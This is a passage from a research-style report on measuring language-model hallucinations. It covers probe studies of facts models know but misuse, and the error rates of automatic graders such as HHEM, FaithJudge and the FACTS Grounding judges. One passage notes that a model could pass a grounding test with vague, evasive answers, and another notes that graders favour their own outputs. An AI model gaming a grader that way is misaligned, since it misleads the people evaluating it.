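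In separate conversations, the model also answers two yes-or-no questions, or probes, about whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. The first probe tests whether the model knows the fact that rules out Einstein, the wrong candidate. The second tests whether it knows that Witten, the right candidate, fits. The model has no search tools for any of these questions.

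To find pairs that are easy to confuse, Hu and colleagues took the Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and had a program pick the most similar profiles. Gemini wrote the descriptions and ChatGPT filtered out faulty ones. Gemini's low error rates may be partly due to its role in writing the test.

The table gives the results for four models at two levels of reasoning. In the last column, the prompt included both scientists' full profiles.

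| | Error rate | Passed both probes | Error rate after passing both | Share of errors made after passing both | Error rate with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
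| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

Claude at low effort passed both probes on 2,233 questions, or 76.34% of the total. It still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of these (18.99%). It made 699 errors altogether, so 60.66% of them came after it had stated both deciding facts correctly.

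Gemini has the highest share of errors on questions where it passed both probes, about 80%, but it made only 92 errors at that setting. A model that passes nearly every probe will make most of its errors on such questions, however few errors it makes. The error rate after passing both probes is a better measure of how often a model fails to use what it knows.

Knowing the facts did help. When Claude at low effort missed at least one probe, it chose the wrong scientist 39.7% of the time, about twice as often as when it passed both. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

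### Whether passing the probes proves knowledge

Each probe has only two possible answers, so a model can pass by luck. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often that happened. Suppose a model answers at random whenever it doesn't know a fact. If it knows one of the two facts, it passes both probes half the time and exactly one the other half. If it knows neither, it passes both a quarter of the time, exactly one half the time, and neither a quarter of the time. Adding these up gives

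lucky double passes ≈ questions with one probe right − questions with neither right

Claude at low effort got exactly one probe right on 667 questions and neither right on 25, so about 642 of the 2,233 questions where it got both right would be lucky passes. It chose the wrong scientist on 39.9% of the 667. If it did equally badly after lucky passes, they would account for about 256 of the 424 errors it made after getting both probes right. The other 168 are 24% of all its errors, far below the published 61%.

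The same calculation leaves 22% for GPT-5.2 at low effort and 11% at high effort, 14% for DeepSeek without reasoning, and more than half for Gemini at both settings. For DeepSeek with reasoning and Claude at high effort, it leaves nothing.

For Claude at high effort, though, the calculation attributes 103 errors to luck, but the model made only 66 errors after passing both probes, so the assumption must overstate the role of luck there. One reason may be that guesses aren't completely random. A model with a faint memory that Einstein won the prize will tend to pass the probe and also to choose Witten. A firm false belief also breaks the assumption, because a model that holds one fails the probe every time instead of sometimes passing by luck. For Claude at low effort, the true share is probably between 24% and 61%. Asking each probe several times in different words would narrow the range.

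Faulty reference answers are a less likely explanation for these errors. If Witten had in fact won the prize, a well-informed model would answer that he had and fail the second probe, so the question would not be in the group where the model passed both. A question with a flawed description could still be in that group, for example if one detail fits only the wrong candidate.

The probes are also easier than the main question. A probe covers only a named person and award, whereas the main question requires the model to check the award for each candidate without being prompted, and then to handle the word "never". Reasoning lets a model do this step by step. On questions where the model passed both probes, Claude's error rate fell from 19.0% at low effort to 2.6% at high effort, and DeepSeek's fell from 34.5% without reasoning to 6.0% with it. These models had often failed to recall a fact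 when not asked for it directly, which fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning recovers stored facts. But GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini did slightly worse.

So the probes show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model doesn't know a fact, though they don't show that it had everything it needed for the main question.

### Whether familiar associations are to blame

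Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a line of inference that follows the condition that determines the answer and a "shortcut" that follows an association common in the training data. For example, relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may answer "Einstein" to a question about a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortcut wins if it was more frequent in training. One assumption is that, once the question has named the two candidates, the rest of the text doesn't change their relative plausibility. But the rest of the text contains the condition that determines which candidate is correct. Assuming it has no effect leaves only the training frequencies to settle the answer, so the theorem describes what happens when a model ignores the condition but doesn't explain why a model would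 ignore it.

An extension in their appendix is more realistic. It lets the text strengthen or weaken any association by up to a factor B, which gives

odds in favour of the shortcut ≥ (training weight of shortcuts / training weight of correct associations) / B²

If B is 3, a shortcut with more than nine times the weight of the correct association is certain to dominate. With a smaller advantage, the outcome depends on how strongly the model responds to the text. Nobody outside the companies that developed the tested models can calculate this ratio, because the training data are secret. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure training frequencies and can't identify them as the cause of any particular error.

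They did test a simple version of the idea, that models favour the more famous name. They scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but every model erred less often on those questions than on the rest. Claude at low effort chose wrongly on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the rest.

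Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be more specific than fame, such as an association between a scientist and a particular university or prize. Another, simpler explanation is that models recall facts about famous people more easily. The deciding fact is always about the wrong candidate, and models can rule out Einstein because they know he won a Nobel Prize. On this reading, many of the errors are failures of recall and don't involve a strong association with the wrong name.

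If common associations in similar training data caused the errors, different models should often make the same ones. All eight configurations missed the same ten of the 2,925 questions, including one that asks models to choose between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold on the basis of an award. That is far more than chance would produce if the models erred independently, but a few unusually obscure facts or badly written questions would have the same effect. The problem also extends beyond scientists. On 1,500 more questions in the same format, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 7.2% of the time for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings.

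### Testing a fact six times

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test of knowledge to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge collections that ask for a short answer in words instead of a yes or no. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the fact only if all six answers matched the reference answer. A model is very unlikely to guess correctly six times in a row when the answer could be, for example, any animal or ocean.

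Very few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the models got about 66% of the questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the figures were about 32% and 63%.

Simhi and colleagues then repeated the questions that a model had always answered correctly, using four different kinds of introduction. "Realistic" introductions resemble ordinary requests to a chatbot, "truthful" ones ask for accurate answers, and "persona" ones adopt a manner, such as that of a hesitant speaker. The fourth kind contains deliberate typing errors and describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The table shows the range of error rates across the three models.

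| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Llama, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The instruction may not have caused the error. The six-answer test showed the model three sample questions with answers, while the later prompts showed only one, and that difference alone could have made some answers wrong. The scoring required an exact match, but this seems to have rejected few correct answers. The researchers checked 40 of the answers marked wrong and found one that was essentially right.

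To check their division into known and unknown facts, they altered the models' internal activity while the models were answering, a technique called steering. They took the average activity during correct answers (F) and during wrong ones (H), and shifted the current activity E towards the first:

new E = E + α(F − H)

The number α sets the strength of the shift. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored, so it should mainly correct errors on known facts. It corrected 13–21% of those errors, and 5–7% of errors on facts classed as unknown. The difference supports the classification but doesn't show a sharp division between the two classes. The model had probably stored some of the "unknown" facts but failed to produce them in any of the six attempts, and steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

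Two models also tended to get different questions wrong, even among facts they both knew. For those facts, the overlap between their sets of missed questions scored 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. This is evidence against explaining the errors only by associations that all models learn from similar text.

### Errors made with confidence

Simhi and colleagues combine knowledge with certainty, meaning how strongly a model favours its answer, to get four kinds of error:

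| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The remedy depends on the kind of error. A system can prevent the two kinds on the right, where certainty is low, by abstaining. Searching for documents should help most with the two in the bottom row, where the model lacks the fact. A check on certainty would not catch certainty misalignment, and neither would a system that searches only when the model seems to lack a fact. Simhi and colleagues report that certainty misalignment occurred in 9–43% of cases. Some methods for reducing hallucination did well on average but poorly on these errors.

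Scientist QA presents a similar difficulty. DeepSeek without reasoning rated its confidence at an average of 84.9 out of 100 both when it was right and when it was wrong. Gemini's ratings were more useful, averaging 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones at low effort. Hu and colleagues also tried to detect errors by Llama 3.1 8B from signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. These methods scored 0.53–0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.987.

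### What changes when the model has the evidence

When the prompt includes both profiles, which is close to an oracle condition, errors on Scientist QA almost disappear. Claude at low effort went from 699 errors to five, and six of the eight configurations made none. The exception was DeepSeek without reasoning, which still made 99 errors. By the rule of three, a model with no errors on 2,925 questions has a plausible error rate of at most about 0.1%.

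The models could therefore compare two candidates well once they were given the facts. Most of their difficulty was in recalling the right fact when they needed it, and a document removes that step. In many of these cases, Claude had stated the facts correctly in reply to the probes, so the improvement doesn't mean that it hadn't known them.

The near-zero rates don't show that models would do as well with longer documents. A profile is a short list, and the model only has to check whether it contains one entry. FinanceBench and OfficeQA Pro questions often require the model to choose among similar figures and then calculate, even when it is given the page.

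A second test by Hu and colleagues is closer to that situation because the prompt contains the condition that decides the answer. It has 500 everyday choices in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the example that inspired it, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there. In another example, the payroll office scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund, so the employee should give payroll a copy.

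DeepSeek without reasoning chose wrongly on 36.4% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2%, GPT-5.2 on 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 3.6%. These errors can't come from a failed search, and probably few come from missing knowledge, since the questions rely on common knowledge, such as that a car wash needs a car. The errors suggest that a model can overlook a condition it has just been given. The rates are rough because some reference answers are debatable. One question asks how to tell a projection operator, who is busy during a live show, that a spare cable is under the console. The reference answer is to send a message over the show's chat, but speaking to the operator quietly might work just as well. Bad advice also fits the definition of hallucination less well than a false statement does.

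Most of the other results come from closed-book tests, so they can't measure the residual error rate. The 4–14% in *HACK* is the share of known facts that three small models, given no document, got wrong after the prompt was changed. Scientist QA also instructs the model to choose one of two names, so it can't test whether the model would abstain if allowed to.

Separate probes would also work in the oracle condition. After a wrong answer on FinanceBench, for example, a researcher could give the model the same pages and ask for each figure the calculation needs. If the model reads every figure correctly, the error lies in how it selected or combined them. For the small-boats question, the researcher could ask for the last date that the total of 14,526 covers. If Gemini answered 1 August but still gave 12,210 for January to June, it would have known the date but not used it.

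## Errors made by automatic graders of summaries

Fixed rules can score the short answers in RIKER, but two correct summaries of the same document may have hardly a sentence in common. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, therefore uses a trained classifier to grade the summaries on its hallucination leaderboard. As in the oracle condition, each model receives the evidence in its prompt, here a document to summarise using only the information it contains. But the classifier also makes mistakes, which could account for much of a measured rate of only a few per cent.

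### How the classifier works

The classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares a summary with its source and produces a score between 0 (very likely a hallucination) and 1 (consistent with the source). Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if its score is below 0.5. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries below that threshold, leaving out documents it declined to summarise.

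Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a short text about the film *Boyhood* that names neither the director nor the writers. A summary of it adds that Richard Linklater directed the film, which is true, and that he wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The first version of the classifier gave this summary 0.9788, close to a perfect score, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.2576.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the open version of Vectara's HHEM-2.1 has only 110 million parameters. Its training data included RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations, but Vectara keeps other training details confidential. The small size makes grading fast. By Vectara's measurements, HHEM-2.1 checks a long text in 0.6 seconds, while a method that uses GPT-4 can take 35.

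Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and one of its models, Mockingbird 2 Echo, ranked fifth on the original leaderboard.

### Rates on the original and the harder documents

The original leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and calculated rates from the 831 that every model had summarised. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* has a copy of the results from August 2025. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest rate, 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7%. Those rates correspond to five and six summaries out of 831.

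The leading models had become hard to tell apart, so in late 2025 Vectara introduced a set of more than 7,700 articles. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had rates that were not much higher. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. The table shows four models that were tested on both sets.

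| | Original documents | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

GPT-5 had half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the original documents and at least three times its rate on the harder ones. The harder articles are one likely reason for the increase, since Vectara found higher rates for long and complex articles within the new set. But the prompt also changed, and now forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. The grader changed too, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. The two columns therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the documents.

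Large models released in 2026 also have high hallucination rates on the harder set. CodingFleet lists 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, even though it did well on AA-Omniscience, with an index of 26.2. Abstaining on unknown facts is evidently a different skill from staying within a supplied text.

### How false alarms raise a low rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. If a model's true hallucination rate is p, the grader correctly flags p × Se of all its summaries. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the faithful ones, so

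observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose a model hallucinates in 1% of its summaries, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. For 1,000 summaries, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Faithful | 29.7 | 960.3 | 990 |
| Total | 38.7 | 961.3 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged summaries are faithful. A perfect model would still have an observed rate of 3%, because p would be zero, leaving only 1 − Sp. Wrong reference answers have the same effect in a test such as OfficeQA Pro.

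The grader's two kinds of error offset each other when it misses as many hallucinations as it raises false alarms:

p × (1 − Se) = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

With the figures above, this happens when p is 3/13, or about 23%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. False alarms matter most for the best models because nearly all their summaries are faithful.

The leaderboard's lowest rates limit how common false alarms can be. Finix-S1-32B had an observed rate of 0.6%, so HHEM-2.1 can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of its faithful summaries. That puts the detector's specificity on these summaries at about 99.4% or higher, well above the 97% in the example. The lowest rate on the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3%, allows more false alarms. If HHEM-2.3 had a specificity of 97% there, false alarms would account for nearly all of that 3.3%.

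### Summaries on which graders disagree

People have to check the same summaries to find out how accurate such graders are. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithBench* for 750 summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard, covering 75 passages and ten models. They chose passages for which popular automatic graders disagreed about the summaries from at least seven of the ten models. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. At least two annotators checked each summary, marked any unsupported words and explained why.

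Whether a statement is supported can be a matter of opinion, so the annotators used more categories than "faithful" and "hallucinated".

| Category | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Not in the source, but a reader would accept it from general knowledge or logic | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
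| Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicts the source | The writer ate the pizza | The writer threw it away |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | Neither supported by the source nor known to be true | The writer ordered a pizza | The pizza is delicious |

The annotators worked alone at first and then discussed their differences. Before the discussions, agreement in some batches was no better than chance. Afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.749 for telling unwanted hallucinations from fully consistent summaries. It was between 0.58 and 0.68 when the disputed categories were included.

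The ranking of models also depends on which categories are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A strict grader and a lenient one could therefore report very different rates for this model and both be correct by their own standards.

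Bao and colleagues measured graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3%. The best score was 62.3%, from RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o to check a summary one statement at a time. These figures don't apply to ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. They are also a little unfair to HHEM, because its open version was one of the graders whose disagreements were used to choose the summaries.

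On three less selective collections, Tamber and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 64% to 77% for the open version of HHEM-2.1, which did best on summaries by models that predate ChatGPT. No grader they tested in the usual way, without human-marked examples, reached an average of 78% across these three collections and FaithBench.

### Hallucinations that the grader missed

For nine of the 13 graders in FaithBench, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the grader had judged consistent. Errors of this kind make a model look better than it is.

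FaithBench can also be used to check some of the leaderboard's rates. Its 75 passages come from a set of about 1,000, so the hallucinations that annotators found in them give a minimum rate for the whole set. For example, the annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries, so its true rate would be 3.0% even if its other 925 summaries were perfect. The table compares this minimum with the leaderboard's figure for five of the ten models.

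| | Unwanted hallucinations in 75 summaries | Minimum rate for 1,000 documents | Leaderboard rate, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33 | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the first three models, the leaderboard rate is about half of the minimum. HHEM-2.1 therefore seems to have missed at least half of GPT-4o's unwanted hallucinations, even if every summary it flagged did contain one. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard rates cover only 831 documents and FaithBench uses the most severe label that any annotator gave. Using the majority label instead would reduce the number of unwanted hallucinations across all ten models by about 7%, too little to close the gap for these three.

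The grader's errors also affected models differently. On the leaderboard, Qwen2.5 7B has about half the hallucination rate of Llama 3.1 8B, but people found more unwanted hallucinations in Qwen's summaries of the FaithBench passages. Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order of the ten models with the order based on human labels, and found that 16 of the 45 pairs of models were reversed. A random order would reverse about 22.

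Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a 2026 result in which a Vectara detector raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. At those rates, a model that hallucinated in 10% of its answers would appear to hallucinate in only 2.7%. Another system in the same test, RT4CHART, caught 71.8% of the hallucinated answers, but about 15% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated.

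### Showing the grader known errors

Tamber and colleagues got better results by giving the grader human judgments. Before OpenAI's o3-mini grades a summary, their system, FaithJudge, gives it the other nine FaithBench summaries of the same passage, with the annotators' marks and comments. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (a sensitivity of 81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (a specificity of 87%). When it ranked the ten models, it put six pairs in the wrong order.

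FaithJudge still had difficulty with the disputed categories, flagging 38 of 67 questionable summaries and 34 of 84 benign ones. It also needs people to label several summaries of a document before it can grade another, so it can't easily replace HHEM on thousands of new articles. On passages this difficult, a perfect model would still have an observed hallucination rate of about 13%.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) gives a small example of how much the choice of grader matters. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at the Swedish university KTH, asked models to write his biography from memory and marked the errors himself. One model invented awards, and another named the wrong university for his doctorate. He then gave five models a list of the false statements he had found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography.

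In the table, recall (or sensitivity) is the share of real errors that the grader found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. Recall divided by precision gives the grader's error count as a percentage of the true count.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Errors counted, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 134% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 93% |
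| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 135% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 128% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99% | 88% | 89% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the true number of errors, but only because the errors it missed and its false flags nearly cancelled out. It missed 43% of the errors, and 39% of its flags were wrong. A researcher who checked only the total would have considered it the best of the five graders. Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded far more accurately, although it had made four errors when it wrote the biography.

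The task is easier than ordinary grading because the graders only had to match text against a list of errors, and they had no way to find others. These results therefore don't show how well the same models would detect new hallucinations.

### Several graders in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, uses language models as graders and averages their results. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe the first version, which has 1,719 requests about supplied documents. For example, a model might have to summarise a medical study or explain a court's conclusion using only the document. A response fails if any of its claims lacks support.

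Jacovi and colleagues originally used three graders, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favour their own writing. In this test, the graders rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of one grader's preference, but it doesn't remove errors that all the graders make.

A model could do well on such a test by writing very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this reply, but it doesn't answer the question. The graders therefore also judge whether each response addresses the request. In the first version, a response failed this check only if all three graders rejected it. The check lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Vectara's leaderboard reports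 how many documents a model declined to summarise, but it doesn't penalise vague summaries in this way.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the three graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. They compared the new graders with human labels on 320 responses, 252 grounded and 68 not. The counts below follow from their reported precision and recall.

| | Ungrounded responses flagged | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
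|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 115 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about as many responses as were actually ungrounded, but fewer than half of those it flagged were ungrounded. GPT-5 caught more of the ungrounded responses but also raised many more false alarms.

If the graders made errors at these rates on the benchmark itself, a perfect model would score about 78%, the average of their two specificities. The highest score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the missing 25.8 points could be due to false alarms, so the model may have given unsupported or evasive answers to far fewer than a quarter of the requests.

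### Correcting an observed rate

If researchers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true rate:

p = [observed rate − (1 − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with an observed rate of 3.87%, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, which is the original 1%.

The correction works less well near zero because it subtracts two numbers of almost the same size. If the specificity were 98% instead of 97%, the estimate would be 2.1%, and if it were 96%, the estimate would be −0.2%, which is impossible. People would have to label about 1,100 faithful summaries to measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point. FaithJudge's specificity was measured on 203 consistent summaries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%.

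Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies any error in the observed rate. With the grader in the example, the error grows by 15%. At HHEM-2.1's balanced accuracy on FaithBench, the divisor is about 0.105, so the error becomes more than nine times as large. For a grader that guesses at random, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

The FACTS figures show how wide the uncertainty can be. Averaged over the two graders, sensitivity is 58.1% and the rate of false alarms is 22.0%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corrected rate is then

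(25.8 − 22.0) / (58.1 − 22.0) = about 10%

If the true rate of false alarms were four points lower, the result would be about 19%, and if it were four points higher, it would be slightly below zero. An error of that size is quite possible in a test with 252 grounded responses. (The calculation is also approximate because evasive responses count towards the 25.8%.)

#### Different errors for different models

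The same correction gives a rate of 116% for OpenAI's o3, which scored 36.2% on FACTS Grounding. With a sensitivity of 58.1%, the graders would flag at most 58.1% of a model's responses, even if none were grounded. Yet o3 failed on 63.8% and o4-mini on 70.7%. Evasive answers may explain some of the difference. The graders probably also caught a larger share of these models' errors than of the errors in the 320 test responses, perhaps because these models' errors were more obvious or each response contained more of them.

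Applying the same correction to every model can make comparisons misleading if the grader's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 1% of their summaries, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 97% for one and 99% for the other. Their observed rates would be 3.9% and 1.9%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 98% would give 2.1% and −0.1%, so the models would still look different even though they hallucinate at the same rate.

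Differences in writing style could easily have this effect. On the original Vectara documents, Claude Sonnet 4's summaries averaged 116 words and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 65. A longer summary gives the grader more statements to flag wrongly.

The safest remedy is for people to check a sample of each model's summaries. When the observed rate is low, they can check every flagged summary and remove the false alarms. GPT-4o's 1.5% on the original leaderboard, for instance, came from only about 12 flagged summaries. Finding the missed hallucinations takes more work, because they are scattered among the summaries that the grader passed. If people checked 300 of these at random and found no hallucinations, the rate among the rest could still be up to 1%, by the rule of three.
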